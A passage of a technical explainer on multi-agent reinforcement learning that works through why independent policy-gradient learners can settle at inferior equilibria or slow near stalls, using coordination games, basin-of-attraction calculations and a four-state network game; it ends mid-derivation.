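# Why independent policy-gradient learners can stall at non-optimal stationary points in multi-agent stochastic games

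## Stochastic games, independent learners and the kinds of stationary point

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and improve by trial and error. The simplest way to train them is to have each agent run a single-agent algorithm without accounting for the others' learning. If each agent updates its policy by gradient ascent on its own expected reward, the method is called independent policy gradient.

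With a single agent, any policy that policy-gradient updates leave unchanged is optimal under fairly mild conditions. With two or more agents that guarantee fails, even if they all receive the same reward and observe everything. Because of the form of the gradient, learning can stop at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, although a coordinated change would improve it. For the same reason, it can slow almost to a halt at joint policies that some agent could easily improve alone.

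### The game and the learners

A stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, has a set of states and $n$ agents. At each step, every agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a_i$. The joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines each agent's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each possible next state. An action therefore affects both the agent's immediate reward and whether play later reaches better or worse states, as *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) points out. A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with only one state is a payoff table that the agents play repeatedly.

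Agent $i$'s return $J_i$ is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$, the probability with which it takes each action in each state. Because the agents draw their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is a product, $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. A joint policy of this form is called a product policy. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the limits of product policies with a meal. One controller picks vodka or milk, the other picks pickles or cereal, and the ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. Independent controllers cannot produce this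 mixture, because if they sometimes serve each of these two meals, they will also sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

When the agents share a reward and all observe the state, the restriction does not lower the best achievable value. A central controller choosing joint actions would face a Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, and independent agents can represent any deterministic joint policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that this reduction does not establish whether independent agents will reach that policy. Under the restriction, agents cannot move probability directly from one good joint action to a better one, as a central controller can. They have to put some probability on mismatched combinations of actions along the way.

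Two ways of writing a policy as numbers recur in the theory. Under the direct parameterisation the learned parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and each agent repeats the update

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}J_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection returns the nearest valid set of probabilities. Under the softmax parameterisation the agent keeps an unrestricted number $\theta_i(s,a_i)$, a logit, for every state and action. It takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta_i(s,a_i))$ and updates $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i$. Practitioners mostly use softmax because it needs no projection. In both cases all agents update at once, and a stationary point is a joint policy that the exact update leaves unchanged. Under the direct parameterisation the raw gradient need not be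 zero there. At a corner, where an agent plays one action with certainty, the gradient may point out of the valid region and the projection then undoes the step.

When agents share a reward, their ignorance of one another only partly explains the stalls. Peshkin and colleagues proved that separate learners who update simultaneously make the same updates as one central learner performing gradient ascent on the shared return over product policies. Li, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits*, prove the corresponding result for one-state games in which the agents do not know that others exist. Together, the agents' updates form an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the shared objective. The paper also proves that, for two agents with two actions each, rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitably chosen step size, the average expected squared length of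 the gradient over $T$ rounds is at most $8/\sqrt{T}$ for any payoff table. The learners therefore reach nearly stationary policies, but the bound does not show that these policies are close to optimal.

### What one agent's gradient contains

For the direct parameterisation, *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives the gradient of agent $i$'s return as

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_\pi(s)\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i).$$

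Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that play spends in state $s$. The other factor is the averaged action value,

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $Q_i(s,a)$ is agent $i$'s expected return if the joint action $a$ comes first and everyone follows the current policies afterwards. Each of the agent's actions thus has a single number attached to it, and that number is an average over what the others do at present. What the action would be worth if the others changed as well does not enter.

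The softmax gradient, which Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, write out, has one more factor:

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_i(s,a_i)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_\pi(s)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a_i).$$

The averaged advantage $\bar A_i$ is $\bar Q_i$ minus the current value of the state, so it is positive for actions that do better than the agent's current mix of actions.

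A small game that Peshkin and colleagues took from Craig Boutilier makes the formula concrete. In the starting state agent 1 alone decides. One choice leads to a safe state, where both agents receive 5 whatever they do. The other leads to a risky state, where each picks $a$ or $b$ and both receive 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 chooses the risky branch, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play $a$ in the risky state. Apart from a discount that is the same on both branches, the shared return is

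$$J=5(1-p)+10\,p\,(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

Suppose agent 2 plays $a$ with probability 0.6. Then agent 1's averaged value in the risky state is $0.6\cdot 10-0.4\cdot 10=2$ for $a$ and −2 for $b$. Matching on $a$ gives a reward of 10, but both averaged values are below the safe branch's value of 5, so agent 1's gradient points towards the safe branch. As agent 1 takes that branch more often, the factor $d_\pi(s)$ for the risky state shrinks, which also shrinks the gradient that would move both agents towards matching.

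### One learner: a small gradient means a small loss

A single agent's return is not a concave function of its policy, so nothing in general optimisation theory rules out poor local optima. What rules them out is a property of Markov decision processes, gradient domination. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, state it for the direct parameterisation:

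$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^\star}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi J(\pi).$$

The left side is the optimality gap, the difference between the best achievable value and the current one. The last factor on the right is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy $\bar\pi$, and it is zero exactly at a stationary point. The coverage factor between them is the largest ratio, over all states, of the time the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ spends in a state to the probability $\mu$ that an episode starts there.

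The proof starts by writing the optimality gap as a sum, over the states that the optimal policy visits, of the advantages of its actions relative to the current policy. Replacing each advantage with the largest one available in that state does not lower the sum. The new sum is at most the coverage factor times the same sum weighted by the current policy's visits, and this reweighted sum is the gain predicted from the gradient. So if a policy is not optimal, some state has an action with positive advantage, and the gradient points toward that action as long as the agent visits the state.

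An example from Agarwal and colleagues shows why that proviso matters. They construct a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, and consider policies that choose the forward action with probability below 1/4 in every state. Once the chain is long enough for their result to apply, the length of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H=600$ that is less than $10^{-71}$, while the policy falls short of the best value by about 75 or more. The gradient is exact here, so better estimates would not help. Starting episodes from states all along the chain would help, because the coverage factor would then be finite.

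### Several learners: the same bound on a different gap

Now fix the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The other agents' behaviour becomes part of the environment, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions are averages over the others' actions. The single-agent inequality applies to it directly:

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\le\;\left\|\frac{d_{\pi'}}{d_\pi}\right\|_\infty\;\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,(\bar\pi_i-\pi_i)^\top\nabla_{\pi_i}J_i(\pi),$$

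for every alternative policy $\pi_i'$, with $\pi'=(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$. The right-hand side looks almost the same as before. On the left, though, only agent $i$ has moved. The inequality bounds what one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, and the largest such gain over all agents is the Nash gap. A joint policy with a Nash gap of zero is a Nash equilibrium. So, provided that every policy visits every state, *Gradient play in stochastic games* concludes that under the direct parameterisation the stationary points and the Nash equilibria are the same set. Giannou and colleagues use the same equivalence for games that end at random times, and *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the inequality behind it to a wider class of games with any number of players.

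No such inequality holds for the team's optimality gap. Bounding it would require comparing the current joint policy with one in which several agents have changed at once, and the gain from that change may not appear in any agent's averaged values. In Boutilier's game, let $p=0$ and $x=y=\tfrac12$. The risky branch is worth 0 on average against a random partner, so agent 1 gains nothing by taking it. Agent 2's choices make no difference, so the Nash gap is 0, but the optimality gap is 5.

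The condition that every state be visited matters here too. If $p=0$ and $x=\tfrac12$ as before, but agent 2 plays $a$ with certainty in the risky state, the policies are not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could gain 5 by taking the risky branch and playing $a$. They are still stationary. The gradient with respect to $x$ is exactly zero because the risky state is never visited, and the branch has an expected payoff of 0 as long as agent 1 would play at random there. If some training episodes began in the risky state, agent 1 would learn to match agent 2's action and would no longer stall.

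Hidden information also breaks the equivalence. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses left or right without observing which of three states, L, middle or R, the system is in. Choosing left moves the system from R to the middle and from the middle to L, and keeps it in L if it is already there. Choosing right does the reverse. The reward is 1 in L and R and 0 in the middle. If the agent chooses left with probability ½, the advantage of left in L cancels its equal disadvantage in R, so the gradient is zero, at an average reward of 2/3. Choosing left with probability ¼ would raise the average reward to 10/13. The stationary point is the worst policy available, so a small change in either direction would restart learning.

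### What "optimal" means

When all agents share one reward, a joint policy is optimal if no other joint policy gives the team a higher return. The optimality gap is the difference between the optimal return and the policy's return.

When agents have different rewards, different equilibria can give each agent different returns, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. Such a game therefore generally has no single optimal value against which to measure a shortfall. A joint policy is still inferior if another gives every agent a higher return, and this is the comparison that matters for self-interested learners. Joint policies can also be compared by total reward, but that involves a judgement about how to weigh one agent against another.

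Leonardos and colleagues study Markov potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly what an agent gains whenever that agent alone changes its policy. A shared-reward game is the special case where the potential is the team's return. In every Markov potential game, independent learners in effect climb the potential together, so they provably approach an equilibrium. The maximum of the potential can still be bad for every agent, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where it is mutual defection. In games without a potential, each agent climbs a different function, and learning may never settle.

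### Where learning stops or slows

For a shared reward, the places where independent learners come to rest or nearly so fall into four kinds.

| Joint policy | Nash gap | Optimality gap | Typical shape of the return nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | 0 | 0 | no higher point anywhere |
| Inferior strict equilibrium | 0 | positive | falls in every direction |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0 | positive if fully mixed | rises in some directions, falls in others |
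| Vanishing gradient away from any equilibrium | positive | positive | flat or nearly flat |

At a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone does worse. The global optimum may itself be strict, in which case an inferior strict equilibrium is locally indistinguishable from it. Peshkin and colleagues argued in 2001 that every strict equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learners. Their proof assumes that the equilibrium lies in the interior of the parameter space. In the usual case of a fully observed game, however, strict equilibria are always deterministic, so they sit at corners of the direct parameter space, or at infinite logits under softmax. The proof also infers a local maximum because the return falls when either agent moves alone, but a function can fall along each of two axes and still rise along the diagonal between them.

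*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that in a Markov potential game the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential. A rough calculation for two agents in a one-state game shows why. Suppose each agent starts at a strict equilibrium and shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ to another action. Each shift on its own lowers the payoff by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Any gain from coordination requires both agents to deviate in the same round, which happens with probability $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the loss is larger than the gain, however large the reward for coordinating.

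At a mixed equilibrium, at least one agent randomises between actions of equal averaged value, since otherwise it would prefer one of them. The equilibrium is fully mixed if every agent gives every action positive probability in every state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that in a Markov potential game, every fully mixed equilibrium is a saddle unless the potential is constant. The gradient is zero there, but arbitrarily small coordinated changes to the agents' policies can raise the potential.

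Partly mixed equilibria can also form a plateau. In Boutilier's game, every joint policy with $p=0$ and $y$ between 0.25 and 0.75 is an equilibrium worth 5, whatever the value of $x$. Across these policies the return does not change with $x$ or $y$, and away from the plateau's edges it falls as soon as $p$ rises. Peshkin and colleagues ran softmax learners on this game and found that the learners typically drifted towards the plateau first. Softmax keeps $p$ above zero, so the agents still entered the risky state occasionally and slowly learned to match. All ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10.

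The fourth kind includes policies that leave important states unvisited and policies that cannot distinguish between hidden states. Softmax adds another source, because the factor $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ in its gradient makes the update close to zero for any action that an agent has almost stopped choosing, even if that action would now be its best choice.

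## A two-action coordination game: how a shared reward gains an inferior local optimum

One state, two agents and two actions are enough to produce an inferior strict equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues, who also constructed the hidden-state example with L, middle and R, use a game in which both agents always receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 2 | 0 |
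| Agent 1 plays $b$ | 0 | 1 |

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play $a$. They draw their actions independently, so they both play $a$ with probability $pq$ and both play $b$ with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The expected reward is

$$J(p,q)=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq,$$

and its partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=3q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=3p-1.$$

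Each agent's derivative depends only on the other agent's policy. For agent 1, $a$ earns $2q$ on average and $b$ earns $1-q$, so the derivative is $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$. Agent 1 therefore moves towards $a$ if agent 2 plays $a$ more than a third of the time, and towards $b$ if agent 2 plays $a$ less often. At $p=q=1/3$ neither agent moves, so this point is the game's mixed equilibrium.

If $p$ and $q$ are both below 1/3, both derivatives are negative. Both agents shift towards $b$, which makes $b$ still more attractive to the other, and they end at $(0,0)$ with a reward of 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues confirm that this corner is a strict local optimum by writing out the change in reward on leaving it:

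$$J(p,q)-J(0,0)=p(3q-1)-q.$$

For $q<1/3$ neither term is positive, and they are both zero only at the corner itself.

Suppose both agents always play $b$, and each then shifts 10% of its probability to $a$. They now match on $a$ in 1% of rounds, match on $b$ in 81% and mismatch in 18%, so the average reward falls from 1 to 0.83. If they keep increasing their probabilities of $a$ by equal amounts, the average reward continues to fall until both play $a$ one-third of the time. It returns to 1 only when both play $a$ two-thirds of the time.

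Zhang and colleagues call the coordinated improvement "invisible to a single-agent gradient". In the formula for $J$, the benefit of moving together comes from the term $3pq$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is $3q$. That derivative is zero if agent 2 never plays $a$. Raising the reward for matching on $a$ from 2 to 1,000 would change the term to $1001pq$, but the gradient at $(0,0)$ would still be $-1$ for each agent. The corner would remain a local optimum, though learners would converge to it from a smaller surrounding region.

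### The same reward under a single controller

Now let one controller choose the joint action, with probabilities $x_{aa}$, $x_{ab}$, $x_{ba}$ and $x_{bb}$ that sum to 1. The expected reward is

$$J(x)=2x_{aa}+x_{bb}.$$

This objective is linear, so it has no inferior local optimum. A controller that always plays $(b,b)$ can move probability $\varepsilon$ directly to $(a,a)$ and gain $\varepsilon$. With projected gradient ascent and step size $\eta$, it moves probability $\eta/2$ per update and reaches the optimum after about $2/\eta$ updates.

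Independent agents cannot follow the controller's straight path between $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. Their joint probabilities always satisfy $x_{aa}x_{bb}=x_{ab}x_{ba}$, and a mixture of $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ without mismatches violates this equation. Product policies form a curved surface inside the set of all joint policies, and only the endpoints of the controller's path lie on it. The reward function is the same for the controller and the independent agents, so the local optimum comes entirely from the restriction to this surface.

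*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) shows the same obstruction with a single agent that has to repeat an action over time. The agent moves between a left and a right state but must go right with the same probability in both. Switching states costs 2, staying left costs 1, and staying right is free. Suppose the agent always goes left, and its probability of going right is then raised from zero to a tiny $d\theta$. A run in which it goes right $m$ times has probability at most $(d\theta)^m$. Only runs with $m = 1$ affect the derivative, and in those the agent incurs the switching cost twice without ever staying in the right state. Runs in which it goes right several times are "lost in higher order terms", as the paper puts it.

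DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to learn a distribution over complete deterministic policies, draw one and follow it for $k$ steps. Their bound on the shortfall from the best deterministic policy shrinks exponentially in $k$. In the coordination game, a distribution over deterministic joint policies is the central controller's $x$. After training, the designer can draw one pair of actions and give each agent its own action, so the agents can act separately. During training, however, the agents need a shared random draw, which independent learners do not have.

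A centralised critic leaves each agent's expected policy update unchanged. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed such critics in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. The critics estimate returns from all agents' actions during training, while each agent keeps its own policy. In the coordination game, a perfect critic would assign 2 to $(a,a)$, but agent 1's expected update still averages over agent 2's current actions, which again gives $2q$ for $a$ and $1-q$ for $b$. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in the climbing game, a related game with three actions, separate and centralised critics give the same policy gradient in expectation, and that both methods converged to an inferior outcome in 50 runs of each.

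Letting one agent see the other's action before choosing changes the set of policies. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with three agents in a line, each with two actions. With independent deterministic policies, all playing 0 and all playing 1 are both stable, meaning no agent can gain by changing its action alone, although all playing 1 is worse. If the second agent sees the first one's action and the third sees the second's, only all playing 0 remains stable. In the 2-1-0 game, an agent 2 that saw agent 1's action would learn to answer $a$ with $a$, and agent 1 would then choose between rewards of 2 and 1. Gradient learners could still stall if agent 1 stopped playing $a$ before agent 2 had learned to answer it with $a$.

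### Which starting points lead to the inferior equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues show that learners starting with $p$ and $q$ both below 1/3 end at $(0,0)$. The full basin of attraction is larger. The calculation below is a worked illustration that goes beyond their example. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so that $p$ changes at the rate $3q-1$ and $q$ at the rate $3p-1$. Adding and subtracting the two rates gives

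$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right)=3\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p-q)=-3(p-q).$$

The difference between $p$ and $q$ shrinks toward zero, while the distance of $p+q$ from 2/3 grows. The agents therefore reach $(0,0)$ if the sum starts below 2/3 and $(1,1)$ if it starts above. The region below the line $p+q=2/3$ is a triangle of area $\tfrac12(\tfrac23)^2=\tfrac29$, so about 22% of uniformly drawn starting points lead to the inferior equilibrium. The average final reward over all starting points is $16/9$, or about 1.78.

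This also holds for steps that aren't tiny. If each agent adds $\eta$ times its derivative and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, an unclipped update multiplies $p+q-2/3$ by the positive factor $1+3\eta$, so its sign stays the same. When $\eta$ is below 1/3, clipping doesn't move the learners across the line $p+q=2/3$ either.

*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) derives the straight boundary for a family of games that includes this one. There, $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of choosing the worse action, so the boundary for these payoffs is $x+y=4/3$.

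An agent's first move does not always show where the agents will end up. From $p=0.6$ and $q=0$, agent 2 first moves towards $a$, because agent 1 plays it often, but agent 1 moves away from $a$ faster, because agent 2 starts out never playing it. By the time $p$ has dropped to 1/3, $q$ has risen only to about 0.13, and from then on both fall to zero. From $p=0.7$ and $q=0$, $p$ drops to about 0.49 and then recovers, and both agents reach the optimum. A high enough initial probability of $a$ for one agent can thus make up for a low one for the other. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, uses this kind of compensation to build a test for larger games. With two actions the test can recover the whole basin, but in experiments on random games the share of starts that it certifies shrinks rapidly as the number of actions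 grows.

Hirota's learners follow replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which an agent changes the probability of an action in proportion to how often it already plays it. Softmax learners also adjust rare actions slowly, and more so. Both kinds have the same equilibria as direct learners but different basins. A further worked illustration compares the three, again with exact gradients and small steps:

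| Learner | Rate of change of $p$, up to a constant | Boundary between the basins | Uniform starts ending at $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $3q-1$ | $p+q=2/3$ | 22% |
| Replicator | $p(1-p)(3q-1)$ | $p+q+\sqrt{pq}=1$ | 26% |
| Softmax | $p^2(1-p)^2(3q-1)$ | $h(p)=h(q)$ with $p\neq q$, through $(1/3,1/3)$ | 30% |

Here $h(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac1p+\frac{2}{1-p}$. The last figure comes from numerical integration, and all three assume that the designer draws the probabilities uniformly, not the logits.

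From a start at $p=0.7$ and $q=0.05$, direct learners reach the optimum because $p+q=0.75$ exceeds $2/3$. Under softmax, however, agent 2's factor $q^2(1-q)^2$ is about a twentieth of agent 1's, so agent 1 shifts away from $a$ long before agent 2 shifts toward it.

Whether direct or replicator learners do better depends on the game. An action is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against a partner who plays each action half the time. Sakos and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-action potential games with two pure equilibria, direct gradient learners do better on average than replicator learners exactly when the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also risk-dominant. The 2-1-0 game meets this condition, since $a$ earns 1 on average against such a partner and $b$ earns 0.5. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) had earlier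 bounded the replicator basins of a similar family of games, using triangles that learners cannot leave.

### Penalties for mismatching

Perhaps the learners mostly succeed because mismatches are so cheap. As another worked illustration, let each mismatch cost both agents $c$. The objective becomes

$$J=1-(1+c)(p+q)+(3+2c)pq,$$

and agent 1 now moves towards $a$ only if

$$q>\frac{1+c}{3+2c}.$$

Without a penalty, the threshold is 1/3. It rises to 0.4 at $c=1$ and about 0.48 at $c=10$, and approaches 1/2 as the penalty grows. The share of uniformly random starting points that end at $(0,0)$ is twice the square of the threshold, so it rises from 22% to 32% and then 46%. It stays below 50% because the penalty also applies to an agent that plays $b$ when its partner plays $a$, which makes $b$ risky too.

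*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses a penalty game of this kind to prove that an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount. Matching on one action pays $K$, matching on the other pays 0, and mismatching pays $-P$. The proof is correct, but a large shortfall does not make the outcome likely. For direct learners the threshold is $P/(K+2P)$. With $P=1$ and $K=100$, it is below 1%, and only about one uniform start in 5,000 leads to the equilibrium worth 0. The two-action version also has no conflict between risk dominance and payoff dominance (the preference for the equilibrium with the higher payoff), although the paper describes the game as such a conflict. Against a partner who plays each action half the time, the better action earns $(K-P)/2$ and the other earns $-P/2$.

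### Why two agents with two actions succeed from uniform play

The shared reward has an inferior local optimum in every game with two agents, two actions each, and two strict equilibria of different value. The proof also serves as a worked example.

The two equilibria must differ in both agents' actions. If they differed in only one, the agent concerned would have to prefer each strictly to the other. So label the better equilibrium $(a,a)$ with reward $A$ and the other $(b,b)$ with reward $B$. Let the two mismatches pay $C$ and $D$, both less than $B$. With $S=A+B-C-D$, the derivatives are

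$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=S(q-q^*),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=S(p-p^*),\qquad p^*+q^*=1-\frac{A-B}{S},$$

where $(p^*,q^*)$ is the mixed equilibrium.

The line $p+q=1$ cuts the square of starting points in half and passes through uniform play. On this line the two derivatives add up to $A-B$, which is positive, so learners can cross it only towards $(1,1)$. The mixed equilibrium lies below the line, which leaves $(1,1)$ as the only equilibrium above the line, and every start above the line leads there. Uniform play and some starts below the line also lead to $(1,1)$, so the better equilibrium has the larger basin.

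The argument also covers softmax and replicator learners. Their rates contain an extra factor, but it is the same for both agents on this line, where $q=1-p$, so it cannot change the sign of the sum. For direct learners, the inferior basin has area $\tfrac12(p^*+q^*)^2$, which is always below one half.

Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare three equilibria for general payoffs: the one learners reach when they start from uniform play, the one with the largest basin of attraction, and the risk-dominant one. In the 2-1-0 game all three are $(a,a)$, with or without the mismatch penalty.

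Two exact learners who start from uniform play can therefore reach the inferior equilibrium only if something else about the game changes, for example if their interests differ. Suppose that matching on $a$ still gives each agent 2 and matching on $b$ gives each 1, but that after a mismatch the agent who played $a$ loses 3 and the other gets 0. Playing $a$ is then better only if the partner plays it more than two-thirds of the time, whereas the threshold would be 4/9 if both agents lost 3. Direct learners who start from uniform play now end at $(b,b)$, as do learners from seven-ninths of starting points drawn uniformly at random. With noisy learning, a few unlucky early rounds can also carry learners from uniform play across the boundary.

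A third is to add actions, though more actions alone do not worsen the average outcome. Sakos and colleagues simulated 100 random games at each size up to 20 actions, with positive rewards for matching and zero for any mismatch. They divided the best possible reward by the average that learners reached from random starts. For direct gradient learners, the mean ratio was between 1.11 and 1.14 at each of the four sizes they report in detail, from 3 to 20 actions. In the 2-1-0 game it is $9/8$, or 1.125. When every mismatch gives zero, the action with the highest matching reward also has the highest average reward against a partner who plays uniformly. Learners that start from uniform play therefore fail only if mismatch rewards are uneven, as in the climbing game, where they give another action the highest average.

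### More than two agents

Now let $n$ agents receive 2 if they all play $a$, 1 if they all play $b$ and 0 otherwise. This worked illustration has the objective

$$J=2\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s probability of playing $a$. If all agents start at the same $p$, each one's derivative is $2p^{n-1}-(1-p)^{n-1}$. They move towards $a$ if $p$ exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+2^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

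The threshold is 0.33 for two agents, 0.41 for three and 0.48 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 from below. An agent's choice affects the reward only if all the others agree on an action. In a large group, a slight preference for either action makes unanimity on that action so much more likely that the twofold difference in reward has little effect.

Uniform play is still on the side of the threshold that leads to the optimum, but the derivative there is only $2^{-(n-1)}$. That is 0.5 for two agents, about 0.002 for ten and about 0.000002 for twenty. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, two agents need about 47 updates to get from uniform play to the optimum, and twenty agents need roughly 900,000. Someone watching the twenty agents' reward could easily conclude that learning had stopped, although the policies are at neither a stationary point nor an equilibrium.

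Sampling also makes the signal intermittent. If the agents estimate the gradient from one round at a time, a round without agreement has reward 0 and produces no update. Ten agents at uniform play agree about once in 512 rounds, and half of those agreements are on $b$. Lowe and colleagues state that, at uniform play, the probability that a single-round estimate points in a direction that improves the reward is proportional to $0.5^n$. In their proposition, the reward is 1 for agreement on either action, but the true gradient at uniform play is then zero by symmetry, so no direction improves the reward to first order. Their proof instead uses a game that gives a reward only when every agent plays 1, and the result holds for that game.

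With more than two agents, uneven penalties can also push the threshold past 1/2. *Knowing What Not to Do* supplies an example.

 In the game that *Knowing What Not to Do* (2024) analyses, $N$ agents receive $r_1$ if they all play 1. Otherwise, each agent that plays 1 costs the team $r_2$. If all agents share the same probability of playing 1, they improve towards the optimum only when it exceeds

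$$\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1+Nr_2}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

With $r_1=r_2$, the threshold is 1/3 for two agents, exactly 1/2 for three, 0.58 for four and 0.77 for ten. Four agents who start from uniform play therefore all learn to play 0. If ten agents share a starting probability drawn uniformly at random, they reach the optimum only 23% of the time. Playing 0 never requires agreement in this game, but playing 1 lowers the team's reward unless every other agent also plays 1. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* shows that, with more than two players, a risk-dominant action can have the smaller basin of attraction, so risk dominance no longer reliably predicts which action the agents will learn.

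## A coordination game with states: guaranteed convergence to equilibrium, not to the optimum

The 2-1-0 game has only one state, so the agents' actions cannot depend on the state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses the same rewards in a game with four states, which record whether each of two agents is in network 1 or network 2. Each agent sees where the other is. At every step, each agent chooses a network and is in that network at the next step with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is in the other network. Both agents receive 2 when they are together in network 1, 1 when they are together in network 2, and 0 when they are apart. The discount factor is 0.95, and the four states are equally likely at the start.

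If both agents always choose network 1, they earn an average of $2\cdot0.81+0.01=1.63$ per step after the first step. If they always choose network 2, they earn 0.83, and if they always choose different networks, they earn 0.27. A deterministic joint policy fixes one choice per agent in each state, so there are $2^8=256$ such policies. A computer check of all 256 found 13 strict equilibria.

### What the thirteen equilibria are worth

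A worked example shows where the equilibria come from. The next state depends only on the agents' choices, not on the current state, so the agents face the same two-by-two game in every state. In all 13 equilibria they choose the same network, but their choice can depend on the current state. There are $2^4=16$ such conventions, since each assigns one of two networks to each of four states. The table lists the 13 that are strict equilibria, with their discounted returns.

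| States in which both choose network 1 | Number of equilibria | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 31.7 |
| Together in either network, or apart in one of the two ways | 2 | 30.2 |
| Together in either network | 1 | 28.7 |
| All except together in network 1 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Together in network 2, or apart in one of the two ways | 2 | 24.1 |
| Together in network 2 | 1 | 23.3 |
| Apart | 1 | 19.5 |
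| Apart in one of the two ways | 2 | 18.0 |
| Together in network 1 | 1 | 17.9 |
| None | 1 | 16.5 |

The paper describes the 13 returns as all different, but three pairs are mirror images in which the agents swap roles, so there are ten distinct values.

In each of the three conventions that fail, the agents stay in whichever network they share and choose network 1 after at least one kind of mismatch. An agent in network 2 can then gain by moving to network 1 alone. It loses some reward at the next step, but its partner follows, and they mostly stay in the better network from then on. States therefore let a single agent lead, which the one-state game does not, but only if the partner's policy already responds to the move. Under the convention worth 17.9, both agents return to network 2 after any mismatch, so moving to network 1 alone achieves nothing.

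*Gradient play in stochastic games* tests exact gradient learners on this game from random starting policies. The return rose at every update in every run, and the Nash gap went to zero, though not steadily. The final returns differed because different starts led to different equilibria. The Nash gap is zero at every equilibrium, but returns at the strict equilibria alone range from 16.5 to 31.7. The game also has a fully mixed equilibrium, where each agent chooses network 1 with probability 0.29 in every state and so spends a third of its time there.

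### Why the Nash gap goes to zero

The guarantee behind these runs covers every Markov potential game. In symbols, the potential $\Phi$ of such a game satisfies

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

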